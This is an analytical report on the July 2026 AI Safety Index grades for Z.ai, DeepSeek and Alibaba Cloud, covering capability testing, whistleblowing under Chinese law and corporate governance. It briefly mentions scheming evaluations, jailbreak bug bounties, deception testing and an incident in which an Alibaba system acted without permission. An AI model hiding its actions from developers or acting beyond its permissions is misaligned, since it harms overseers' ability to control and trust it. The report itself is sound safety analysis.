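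Tang's argument against permanent restrictions on access is reasonable, but it does not explain why Z.ai has no framework. Meta's framework covers open-weight releases and requires safeguards that can withstand attackers who retrain the model. Z.ai could write a similar rule and still publish its weights. It would have to say in advance which test results would make it wait longer than two weeks and which would make it withhold the weights.

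## Unpublished tests for dangerous capabilities

The Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek each an F in Risk Assessment in July 2026. It found almost nothing published on whether their current models could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or could act outside their developers' control. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind shared the top grade, a C+.

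The three Chinese companies may have tested their models without publishing the results. Z.ai, the only one of the three to answer the institute's questionnaire, seems to have run some safety tests itself but said it had commissioned no independent testing before release.

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute named risk assessment as one of the domains with the widest gaps between the top three companies and the rest. It attributed the gaps to limited disclosure, weak evidence of systematic safety processes, and uneven use of robust evaluations.

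### What earns credit

The domain has three indicators on a company's own tests and three on the work of outsiders.

The broadest indicator, Dangerous Capability Evaluations, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, manipulation of people, and scheming, where a model hides its actions from its developer. A company earns credit by explaining in its system card which tests it ran, how, and what it concluded. In one biological test, OpenAI asked GPT-5.5 three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols and compared its answers with those of 12 people with PhDs. Without such a comparison, readers can't tell whether a score is alarming.

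A separate indicator covers elicitation, or drawing out a model's full ability. Testers can use a helpful-only version of the model, give it extra software tools, allow it more time to think, or let it attempt each task several times.

The number of attempts alone can greatly change a test's result. If a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a practice system on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. A company that reported only first attempts would make this model look fairly harmless, even though an attacker could keep trying.

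Human uplift trials measure whether a model makes people better at causing harm. Researchers give the same tasks to people with and without the model and compare their results. In a trial by Panoplia Laboratories, novices did practical laboratory work relevant to a biological threat. Some could use language models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the control group had only the internet. Such a trial can show whether a model helps with hands-on skills, which written questions test poorly.

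Independent Review of Safety Evaluations requires a company to hire outside experts to check its tests, including whether the reported results are accurate and support the conclusions. Pre-deployment External Safety Testing covers tests that outsiders run themselves before a model's public release. For these, the institute looks at how much access and time the testers had, how independent they were, and whether they could publish their findings. OpenAI gave at least one outside tester more than two weeks with GPT-5.5 and offered versions that refused fewer requests, but the testers finished after OpenAI's own staff had begun using the model widely.

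Bug bounties pay outsiders to find ways around a model's safeguards. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new "universal jailbreak", a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many harmful questions. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to get GPT-5.5 to answer all five of the company's biological test questions with a single universal jailbreak.

None of the nine companies reported an uplift trial or an independent review for the model graded in July, so the gap between the Chinese companies and the leaders comes mostly from the other four indicators.

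### The entries for V4, GLM-5 and Qwen 3.5 Max

The Future of Life Institute divides the first indicator into five subjects, so its grading sheet has ten entries for each model, or 30 for the three Chinese models. It found nothing for 27 of them and usually wrote "Not Mentioned". The three exceptions all concern Z.ai. The table compares the Chinese models with Muse Spark, a Meta model that earned its developer a D+.

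| Subject | DeepSeek V4 | GLM-5 (Z.ai) | Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba Cloud) | Muse Spark (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Not mentioned | Z.ai released the version it tested, but gave no details | Not mentioned | High risk without safeguards, moderate or lower with them |
| Cyberattacks | Not mentioned | 43.2% on CyberGym, not counted as risk assessment | Not mentioned | Moderate risk |
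| Automated AI research | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Moderate or lower risk |
| Scheming | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Assessed together with AI research |
| Manipulation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Elicitation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Repeated attempts, software tools and a helpful-only version |
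| Human uplift trials | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Independent review | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| External testing before release | No public mention | None commissioned | No public mention | Eight outside organisations |
| Bug bounty | None found | None found | None found | Up to $30,000 |

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks in which a model tries to reproduce known security holes in real software. The institute noted GLM-5's score of 43.2% but added that it was "not related to risk assessment".

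That decision is debatable. The institute lists CyberGym among Anthropic's cybersecurity tests and lists similar benchmarks for xAI. A model that can find security holes is useful to an attacker whether its developer reports the score as a risk or an achievement. But Anthropic also tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, had the UK's AI Security Institute run a simulated attack on a corporate network, and concluded that the model was about as capable as its predecessor. The Future of Life Institute records no conclusion from Z.ai about how much GLM-5 could help an attacker.

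Z.ai knows how to get better test results from a model. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from Z.ai (Zhipu AI) and Tsinghua University, reports that GLM-5's score on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research, rose from 55.3% to 62.0% when the developers removed old search results from the text the model had to process. Meta used a similar technique in its cybersecurity tests, and the institute lists it as elicitation. Z.ai could run similar experiments on hacking or biology tasks and publish the results.

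The developers also built more than 10,000 software environments for training GLM-5, so a lack of technical skill is unlikely to explain the missing tests. Z.ai claims in *GLM-5* that the model was comparable on average to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 across eight benchmarks, which makes it hard for the company to argue that the model is too weak to need the tests.

Alibaba Cloud may have disclosed more than its blank entries suggest. In the Current Harms domain, reviewers praised its "transparent disclosure of misalignment propensity", meaning its models' tendency to act against people's wishes. Yet in Risk Assessment, the scheming and misalignment entry for Qwen 3.5 Max reads "Not Mentioned". The praise may refer to an earlier model, or to an incident in which an Alibaba system acted without permission, rather than to a test of the current model. Either way, some relevant evidence seems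 to have counted only under Current Harms.

### How Meta earned a D+ and xAI a D-

To assess biological and chemical risks, Meta first tested Muse Spark without safeguards. It measured the model's scientific knowledge, its ability to work out why laboratory experiments had failed, and its skill at longer scientific tasks using software tools. It then compared the results with those of other models. Meta could not rule out that releasing the model without safeguards would substantially help someone make or spread a harmful agent, so it rated the model "high risk". After adding safeguards, it judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower", which met its condition for release.

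An outside expert could challenge any of these steps, for example by showing that the safeguards are easy to bypass. Nothing published about the three Chinese models contains a comparable conclusion that an expert could check.

For the cybersecurity tests, Meta gave the model Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, and up to 30 attempts at some challenges. Eight outside organisations contributed to the safety work, including Apollo Research on deception and Irregular on hacking. They finished their tests before Meta gave its own staff broad access to the model.

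The institute cites 56 pages of Meta's safety report, yet the panel gave the company only a D+. Meta reported no dedicated manipulation tests, no uplift trial and no independent review. Its bug bounty is harder to assess because the institute praises it in the summary for covering catastrophic risks, but says in the grading sheet that it covers only privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data.

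xAI received a D- for much less. The institute's entries on its tests of Grok 4.1 cite only three pages of the model card. xAI ran standard tests of knowledge and skill in biology, chemistry and hacking, measured how often the model deceived or flattered people, and compared some of the results with other models. It assigned no risk level and reported no outside testing, and its bug bounty excludes the model's behaviour. One reviewer saw "gaping holes" in the assessment.

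A Chinese company could probably match that with a few pages of results. The grading scale describes a D as "fragmented assessments" with no external review, which is a low standard for companies that already run long lists of benchmarks. A better grade in this domain would not raise a company's overall score much, though. If Z.ai matched the leaders' C+ in Risk Assessment, its overall score would rise by about 0.3 points, which would move its grade from a D- to a D.

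### Tests that the companies may have kept private

"Not Mentioned" describes the public record, but the grading scale defines an F as "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled", which is a claim about what a company did. The evidence for that claim is stronger on some indicators than on others.

Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it released the version of the model it had tested, which implies that it ran some safety evaluations. This is weak evidence, however, because the survey question offered no answer for a company that had run none.

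Two other survey answers also appear to be Z.ai's, judging by their position in the institute's table. In one of them, the company reports that before release it trained its model to excel at potentially dangerous tasks in one area, deceptive alignment and autonomy, to see how far the model's abilities could go.

This kind of test matters especially for open-weight models, because anyone can download and retrain them in the same way. OpenAI skipped it for GPT-5.5, whose weights it keeps private, but ran it in biology and cybersecurity for its open-weight model gpt-oss. If the answer is Z.ai's, the company ran a relevant and fairly demanding test. Its Risk Assessment entries don't include that test, though the institute's definition of elicitation covers such training.

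In the other answer, the company says it has a written policy to tell a regulator promptly if tests show that a model poses an unacceptable risk, but the policy does not provide for a public statement. If Z.ai also gave this answer, the most worrying results could reach the Chinese government without appearing in a system card.

Z.ai simply answered no when the institute asked about outside testing. The question covered testers without financial or governance ties to the company, so Z.ai might have left out a paid contractor, although other companies did list testers they had paid. The questionnaire still named GLM-4.6 as Z.ai's leading model, but it covered the most capable model then available to the public, and the institute applied the answer to GLM-5.

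In December 2025, the institute gave Z.ai credit for its outside evaluators. Those evaluators may have tested the company's earlier model but not GLM-5, which would help explain Z.ai's lower Risk Assessment grade in July.

There is less evidence about Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The institute found no public mention of outside testing by either company. Each could have a detailed internal report on biological risks, or none.

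The distinction matters less for some indicators. The elicitation indicator partly measures disclosure, because the institute assesses how clearly a company explains its methods. A bug bounty is hard to keep completely secret because it needs outside participants. Members of Anthropic's private programme sign a non-disclosure agreement, but they are allowed to reveal that the programme exists. No such programme is known at the three Chinese companies, which is fairly good evidence that they have no large one.

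American companies also have stronger legal reasons to publish. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, while China has no binding national rule that explicitly addresses frontier risks. If a Chinese company publishes no test results, that is therefore weaker evidence that it did no testing than it would be for an American company.

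Still, the institute has a good reason not to give credit for tests that nobody outside can see. A hospital that installs GLM-5 on its own servers cannot use Z.ai's private results to decide which safeguards to add. Private testing does protect the public if it leads a developer to fix a problem or hold a model back, but outsiders have no way to check whether that happened. (They cannot fully check the American companies' published results either, and the institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful.)

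### The US government's test of DeepSeek V4

Outsiders have also tested Chinese models without the developer asking them to. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. NIST published the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) on 1 May, a month before the index's cut-off.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The cybersecurity benchmark has 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must exploit a planted weakness to find a hidden piece of text. The models worked as agents with a fixed computing budget. DeepSeek V4 scored 32%, the same as OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

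The 32% is an estimate, because CAISI used results from only some of the challenges. It filled in the rest with a method from exam statistics called item response theory, which gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and its chance rises as its ability increases. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the results it had and used them to predict the missing ones. The prediction could be wrong if V4 has unusual strengths or weaknesses that the single ability number does not capture.

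V4 did much better in science. It scored 74% on FrontierScience, a set of olympiad and research-level problems in physics, chemistry and biology, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5 and 72% for Opus 4.6. These problems do not measure whether a model could help build a weapon, and NIST reports no biological or chemical weapons test. Such a test seems worth running on V4 because its science score is close to those of the leading models.

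Across all five fields, CAISI estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI, an American government body, has an obvious interest in this comparison, but it took some precautions. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, included two that are not public, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly. NIST's earlier *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had also found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance and security.

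A weak result in such a test doesn't show that a model is safe. CAISI tested V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings and a simple, standard agent, and it doesn't report trying to retrain the model for hacking. A determined attacker might get better hacking results from V4 than CAISI did.

The index gives DeepSeek no visible credit for CAISI's tests of V4. Its indicator on external testing measures whether a developer gave outsiders meaningful access before release. CAISI could run V4 on cloud computers without DeepSeek's help because the weights were public. The results show how capable the model is, but not whether DeepSeek checked for dangers before releasing it. OpenAI did get credit for CAISI's work, because it gave the agency early access to GPT-5.5.

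Tests by outside Chinese groups, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, also count for a developer under this indicator only if the developer arranged access before release.

Because DeepSeek V4's weights are open, anyone can test it and publish the results without permission, while those who test an unreleased OpenAI model need the company's approval to publish. One could argue that the index gives open weights too little credit here, though a test that finds a serious danger after the weights are public comes too late to stop the release.

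DeepSeek could earn credit by giving its next model to a qualified tester before publishing the weights. It may not want to give an unreleased model to an American government agency, but a Chinese institution such as Shanghai AI Laboratory could test it instead. Z.ai took a step in this direction by having security partners help evaluate GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights.

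## Whistleblowing policies and Chinese employment and secrecy law

When a developer keeps its test results private, its own employees may be the only people who know that a model is dangerous. The AI Safety Index therefore looks at whether employees can report a danger without fear of punishment. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no public whistleblowing policy at Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. It gave Alibaba Cloud 0.5 out of 10 for the quality of its whistleblowing arrangements and gave the other two 0.

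Chinese law gives some protection to people who report their employer to the authorities, but none of it was written for AI safety. Secrecy law also makes it risky to approach foreigners or the press. These laws explain little of the low scores, because most of the points are for internal procedures that a company could adopt without anyone's permission.

### What the three indicators measure

Three of the four indicators in Governance and Accountability concern whistleblowing. Whistleblowing Policy Transparency covers whether outsiders can read a company's policy without a login. A full policy sets out who can report, what they can report and to whom, how the company investigates, and how it prevents retaliation. The most open companies also publish figures on the reports they receive and their outcomes.

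For Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis, the institute itself scores each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items. It took most of them from ISO 37002 (an international standard for whistleblowing systems), guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce, and the European Union's 2019 whistleblowing directive. The items include confirming a report in writing within seven days, giving feedback within three months, and watching for retaliation for at least a year after the investigation ends.

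The institute added four items on AI. One covers employees who report that their company has broken its own safety framework, and another covers employees who report that it has deceived outside evaluators or withheld test results.

The overall score appears to be the average of five group averages, a method that reproduces the published figures for Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba. The AI group has four items and the group on reporting channels has eight, so each AI item counts twice as much as each item on channels. The institute gave 0 points where it found no information, so a zero can mean that a company has no policy or that it keeps its policy private.

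Reporting Culture and Whistleblowing Track Record covers how a company has treated people who spoke up. The evidence includes known cases, agreements that forbid staff to criticise the company, and departures over safety. Good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree they can raise safety concerns without fear. The institute advises reviewers to count evidence from the past 24 months twice as heavily as older evidence, so that companies benefit from reforming.

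### What the institute found at the three companies

The scores for policy quality fall into two clear groups, with Meta at the bottom of the upper one.

| Group of items | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Alibaba Cloud | Mistral | Z.ai | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
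| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI-specific provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Alibaba's score is based on Alibaba Group's code of ethics, which applies to the whole business. The code tells employees to report violations of the law, the code itself or related company policies to a Compliance Officer, and promises that those who do will not face retaliation. It also mentions separate whistleblower rules, but the institute found no public copy of them.

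The code earned 7 out of 10 for the range of misconduct it covers. Its promise of no retaliation earned only 2, probably because full marks require a list of forbidden acts, such as demotion and harassment. The institute links to a version that Alibaba filed with the American securities regulator in 2014, long before it released any Qwen models. Alibaba may have better rules today, but it did not answer the questionnaire, where it could have described them.

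Z.ai answered the questionnaire, but not the part about whistleblowing. In December 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, it chose "Prefer not to answer", although it could have chosen an option stating that it had no policy. In 2026 it replied that nothing had changed since the previous year. Z.ai may have an internal policy it doesn't want to discuss, or it may have none and be reluctant to admit it.

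Google DeepMind also replied in 2026 that nothing had changed, but it had answered the detailed questions the year before and scored 5.6. Meta's score rose from 2.2 to 4.7 between the two editions, after the company answered the questionnaire for the first time. Neither company had published its whistleblowing policy. A Chinese company with a decent internal policy could therefore probably gain several points by describing it to the institute.

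The institute found no whistleblowing policy at DeepSeek, and no known cases of retaliation, disputes over confidentiality agreements or leaks of internal information. It found no such incidents in Z.ai's track record either.

### Alibaba's dismissal of a whistleblower

Alibaba is the only one of the three companies with a known case. In August 2021, an employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. According to the institute, the company had ignored her internal complaints. Her post spread across Alibaba's intranet and Chinese social media. Alibaba then fired the manager, and its then chief executive, Daniel Zhang, called the incident "shameful" and promised zero tolerance for harassment.

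In November, Alibaba dismissed the employee too, accusing her of spreading false information and damaging its reputation. It also dismissed ten other employees who had publicised the case internally. The following month, a vice-president who had resigned over the scandal sued her for defamation and denied ignoring her complaint.

The July 2026 reviewers called this "retaliation against [a] sexual assault whistleblower" and found that Alibaba's record did not match its policy. Although the code had promised no retaliation since at least 2014, Alibaba still dismissed her. It gave other reasons, but firing ten colleagues for spreading the story would probably discourage anyone from raising other kinds of concerns.

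The case is limited evidence about AI safety because it did not concern AI and Alibaba may have changed its procedures since. It was also more than four years old when the institute stopped collecting evidence, so under the institute's guidance it should count for half as much as a recent case. Despite the case, Alibaba received a D- in the domain as a whole, higher than the F given to Z.ai and DeepSeek, which had no known cases.

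### Two readings of an empty record

The July panel disagreed about how to grade companies with neither a policy nor any reported incidents. On the stricter reading, a company gets no credit unless it shows that employees can report a danger safely. The grading scale supports this reading, since it reserves an F for companies with no credible accountability framework.

On the more lenient reading, DeepSeek and Z.ai deserve some credit because neither is known to have fired an employee for raising a safety concern or sued a former employee for criticising it. A reviewer could reasonably hesitate to grade them below a company that has done either.

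The absence of reported incidents is stronger evidence that none occurred when incidents are likely to become public. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 50% chance that a company has retaliated against someone. If 60% of companies that retaliate are found out, the absence of any report lowers that chance to 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. If only 10% are found out, the chance falls only to 0.45/0.95, or about 47%.

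These percentages are only illustrative, but the lower one seems closer to conditions in China, where the state censors the media and employees who go public face serious legal risks. Alibaba's case became public through a viral post, and only after the internal complaint had failed. The stricter reading is therefore more convincing as a judgement of how well employees are protected, though it does not show that Z.ai or DeepSeek has treated anyone badly.

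### Chinese law on reporting an employer

China has no general whistleblower statute comparable to the EU directive, but several laws give employees a right to report, and a few restrict retaliation by employers. The Future of Life Institute, however, tells its reviewers that China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, especially in AI safety.

Under the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, anyone can report violations to the authorities, which must handle the report, keep the person's details confidential and protect their lawful rights. These duties apply to the authorities, not the employer. The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI also let users complain to regulators about services that break the rules. The main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, runs a public reporting centre with a hotline, 12377, though the centre deals mostly with illegal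 online content.

Employees' protection against retaliation by their employer comes mainly from labour law. The Labour Law provides for fines on employers that retaliate against people who report them, but it covers violations of workers' rights. The Work Safety Law forbids companies to dismiss employees or cut their pay for reporting workplace safety problems. It was written with accidents in mines and factories in mind, and a court is unlikely to apply it to an employee who reports that a language model could help someone make a weapon.

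The Labour Contract Law protects employees more generally by limiting the grounds on which an employer can dismiss them. An employee dismissed unlawfully can ask for her job back or for twice the normal severance pay. However, one of the permitted grounds is a serious breach of the company's rules, which may include rules on confidentiality.

In 2019, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a system to reward and strictly protect insiders who report serious violations or major hidden risks. A model with dangerous capabilities could well count as such a risk. But the call was policy guidance to government departments, and an employee could not rely on it in court.

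Secrecy law limits what a whistleblower can disclose and to whom. Employers can require staff to keep trade secrets confidential. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law defines these as commercially valuable information that is not publicly known and that the owner has taken steps to protect. Unpublished test results and training methods could easily qualify. Serious violations are crimes, and since 2021 the Criminal Law has made it a separate offence to unlawfully supply trade secrets to foreign organisations or individuals.

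The State Secrets Law, last revised in 2024, covers classified information on China's national security and interests, including in science and technology. A developer's wish to hide the flaws of an ordinary commercial model does not make the model a state secret. But if the company also works on a government or military project, an employee might have classified material in her files. Unlawfully giving state secrets to a foreign organisation can lead to a long prison sentence. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, extends to other documents and data related to national security.

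### An engineer who believes a model is unsafe

Suppose an engineer at one of the three companies finds that a model due for release next week gives an untrained person workable instructions for making a nerve agent. Her manager tells her to ignore it.

She can first go to someone more senior or, at Alibaba, to the Compliance Officer. Alibaba's code covers breaches of the law and company policy, but the company has no published safety framework, so the release might not break any rule she could cite. If Alibaba had promised to hold back a model with this capability, releasing it would clearly be a violation. Outsiders know of no formal reporting channel at Z.ai or DeepSeek.

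If the company does nothing, she can report it to the Cyberspace Administration. It would help to describe the problem as something existing rules cover, such as a service that produces illegal content or a misleading security assessment. The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in China, so they would not cover a model the company uses only internally. She could also go to the police if she had evidence of a crime.

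A whistleblower should give the authorities only what they need to understand the danger. Officials who carry out assessments and inspections under the Interim Measures must keep trade secrets confidential, so reporting to them is much safer than posting publicly. But no Chinese law clearly gives a whistleblower immunity for every internal document she might attach.

An employee would take a far greater risk by going to a foreign newspaper or to CAISI, the American agency that tested DeepSeek V4. She could face prosecution over trade secrets even if nothing she sent was classified, and she might not know whether any of it was classified. Posting on Chinese social media would avoid the offences that involve foreigners, but the company could still dismiss or sue her.

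If the company fires her, she can take the dispute to labour arbitration and then to court, where the employer must prove it had lawful grounds. Normal severance after four years is four months' pay, and unlawful dismissal would entitle her to double that, although the law caps the monthly amount for high earners. These remedies help her only after she has lost her job, and she might struggle to prove retaliation if the company can point to a breach of its confidentiality rules.

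A good company policy could fill many of these gaps. It could offer her an anonymous channel, an investigator independent of her manager and an appeal to the board. In it, the company could promise not to dismiss or demote her, and not to use its confidentiality agreements against her if she reports to a Chinese regulator. Because the trade secrets belong to the company, such a promise would remove much of the legal risk.

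The company could not authorize a whistleblower to disclose state secrets or another firm's trade secrets. It also could not guarantee that the regulator would act on her report, or protect her from prosecution if she passed classified material to a foreign tester.

These legal limits would lower a Chinese company's score only slightly. One of the 29 items covers protection for employees who go to the media as a last resort. A company that scored 0 on that item and 10 on all the others would score 9.7 overall. If it also scored 0 on the items about the right to report externally and reports to outside safety bodies, it would score 9.0, well above Anthropic's 5.7. Chinese law therefore cannot explain a score of 0 or 0.5.

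### How Western companies treat whistleblowers

Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy by June 2026. Of the seven companies that had not, four are based outside China: Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. Anthropic published its policy after telling the Future of Life Institute in December 2025 that it had no public policy but planned to share more soon.

American law may have encouraged this. California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 protect certain employees of frontier developers who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The engineer in the example would have much clearer protection in California. Both laws also require an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who made the report.

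Strong legal protection doesn't guarantee a public policy, however. Mistral is based in France, which has to apply the EU directive that supplied part of the institute's standard. It says that it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel, but it has published neither the policy nor the details, and its score is the same as Alibaba's. (Mistral's score may even be too high. Its individual items add up to 4 points, compared with Alibaba's 17, and would give an average of 0.1.)

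Even the best policies have large gaps. No company promises to monitor for retaliation for a year after an investigation, and none has an outside body certify its system. Every company except Meta, which received credit for training its staff, scored 0 for system governance and quality checks.

Western companies also have much longer records of disputes with employees. The institute reports that Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling barring a former director from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 per breach. OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature, though it gave sexual discrimination as the reason. A Google DeepMind engineer claims the company fired him for protesting its military work for Israel, which Google denies.

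Some of these cases have little to do with AI safety, and a British judge dismissed all three claims by a Google sales employee who said the company had retaliated against her for whistleblowing. Still, the panel could read both sides' accounts and, in her case, a court's decision. For Z.ai and DeepSeek, it had no disputes or whistleblowing policies to examine.

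## Company ownership and accountability

The remaining indicator in Governance and Accountability, Company Structure and Mandate, measures whether a company's legal form lets it put safety before profit. For this indicator, the Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 only that Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud are for-profit companies. It did not name their owners or anyone who could stop a release.

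Z.ai and DeepSeek's grades for the domain as a whole fell from a D in December 2025 to an F, and Alibaba Cloud's fell from a D+ to a D-. The evidence on the three companies barely changed in between, so the lower grades probably reflect who the reviewers were and what they considered important.

### What earns credit

The indicator covers a company's legal structure, its ownership and the duties of its directors. Companies earn credit mainly for legally binding arrangements that restrain managers or shareholders, such as a cap on investors' returns or an oversight body with real power. The institute reasons that an ordinary company may be legally obliged to favour its shareholders' returns during a race to release new models, even if the release endangers the public.

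Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five members have no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. The trustees choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic, which must notify them before any action that would significantly change the company.

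This structure binds Anthropic less tightly than it may seem. Delaware law requires directors to balance profit against the public benefit, but only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them if they don't. The trustees choose directors but do not make decisions about individual models. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change this structure. Anthropic already had it when it weakened its promise to pause development.

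OpenAI's for-profit business is also a public benefit corporation, and a nonprofit foundation controls it. A committee of the foundation oversees safety across the group. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control, but it dropped the idea after critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. One reviewer called the final arrangement "far better than expected", according to the Future of Life Institute.

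xAI shows how easily a company can drop such a commitment. It became a benefit corporation in Nevada in April 2023 and gave up that status in May 2024 without announcing it. A year later it was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation.

### Who controls the three Chinese companies

Z.ai grew out of research at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026 under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology. State-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in it in 2025. Alibaba, which is also in the index, had invested earlier.

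Hong Kong's listing rules require independent directors to make up at least a third of the board. These directors mainly protect shareholders, and no published rule gives them a say over model releases. As far as outsiders can tell, no such rule gives the state-backed investors a say either. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August, but it has not explained who made that decision or who could have overruled it.

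DeepSeek is a private company that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had co-founded. Company records from early 2025 show that he controlled it, and it had no known outside investors at the time. Liang could therefore almost certainly stop a release. DeepSeek publishes neither an annual report nor an account of how it makes release decisions, so it is unknown whether anyone could stop a release he wanted.

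Alibaba Cloud belongs to Alibaba Group, a Cayman Islands company with shares listed in New York and Hong Kong. The group planned to list the cloud business as a separate company but cancelled this in November 2023, so the group's board and executives have ultimate authority over Qwen. Alibaba's filings describe the board and executives in detail but don't identify anyone with the specific power to block a Qwen model on safety grounds.

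The Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior managers, has the right to nominate a simple majority of Alibaba's directors. Shareholders can remove that right only with 95% of the votes cast at a meeting. The right resembles the power of Anthropic's trust and may be harder to undo. But Alibaba's partners must own shares in the company, while Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake. The partnership also has no legal duty to put safety first. Its nomination right protects the managers' influence, which they could use for or against a cautious release.

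### Why the governance grades fell

The table shows how the institute describes each company's structure and the grades it gave each company for the whole domain. The institute published decimal scores for the domain in December but not in July.

| Company | Structure | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation with an independent trust | B- (2.82) | B |
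| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation | C+ (2.54) | C |
| Google DeepMind | For-profit, part of Google | C- (1.80) | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | For-profit | D+ (1.34) | D- |
| Meta | For-profit | D (1.28) | D+ |
| xAI | Former benefit corporation, bought by SpaceX in 2026 | D (1.20) | F |
| DeepSeek | For-profit | D (1.14) | F |
| Z.ai | For-profit | D (1.08) | F |
| Mistral | For-profit | Not included | F |

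The two grading sheets contain no new reason to mark the Chinese companies down. Both have the same descriptions of the companies' structure, scores for their whistleblowing policies and records of past incidents, and both use the same grading scale.

Anthropic, by contrast, published its whistleblowing policy, and Meta disclosed much more about its own. Although the grading scale is absolute, a reviewer who has just read several detailed policies may judge an empty entry more harshly. The July sheet also cites the California and Illinois laws on internal reporting channels, which could have made reviewers harsher too.

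Reviewers may also have given less weight to company structure, which they were free to do. When the Future of Life Institute explained the December grades, it began with the public benefit status of Anthropic and OpenAI. Its explanation of the July grades is entirely about whistleblowing, where Z.ai and DeepSeek have no measures to cite.

The change in the panel could explain even more. Probably only five of the eight panel members graded this domain, so each had a large influence on the result. Every letter grade is worth a whole number of tenths, so an average of five grades is always a multiple of 0.02. All eight December scores are multiples of 0.02, and neither six nor seven reviewers could have produced them.

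Suppose that both reviewers who later left the panel had graded the domain. Z.ai's five grades would then add up to 5.4. Suppose also that the other three reviewers gave Z.ai the same grades again in July, and that the new member, Robert Trager, gave it an F. The average of the four July grades would fall below 0.7, and so become an F, if the two who left had given Z.ai more than 1.3 on average, just above a D+. On the same assumptions, they would have needed to average more than 1.45 for DeepSeek and 1.35 for Alibaba Cloud.

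Those grades are fairly ordinary, so the turnover among graders could by itself have caused all three falls. The institute doesn't disclose who graded what, but Jessica Newman, one of the two graders who left, is a likely candidate for having graded this section because she specialises in AI governance. Trager also specialises in AI governance.

Alibaba Cloud lost at least 0.34 points in the governance domain, which lowered its overall score by almost 0.06. Governance therefore accounts for about half or more of the 0.11-point decline in its overall score, although no new information about Alibaba's governance had emerged.

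### Do state links lower the grade?

There is little published evidence that reviewers distrusted companies with government investors and graded them lower. The institute mentions no state shareholding in its entries on company structure, and it records American allegations of military ties in a different domain, Current Harms.

The grades offer little evidence that state investors lowered a company's score. In December, Z.ai, which had state investors, scored 0.06 points below DeepSeek, which had none that were known. One of the five reviewers grading Z.ai a single step lower could account for that gap. In July both companies failed, as did two non-Chinese companies, xAI and Mistral.

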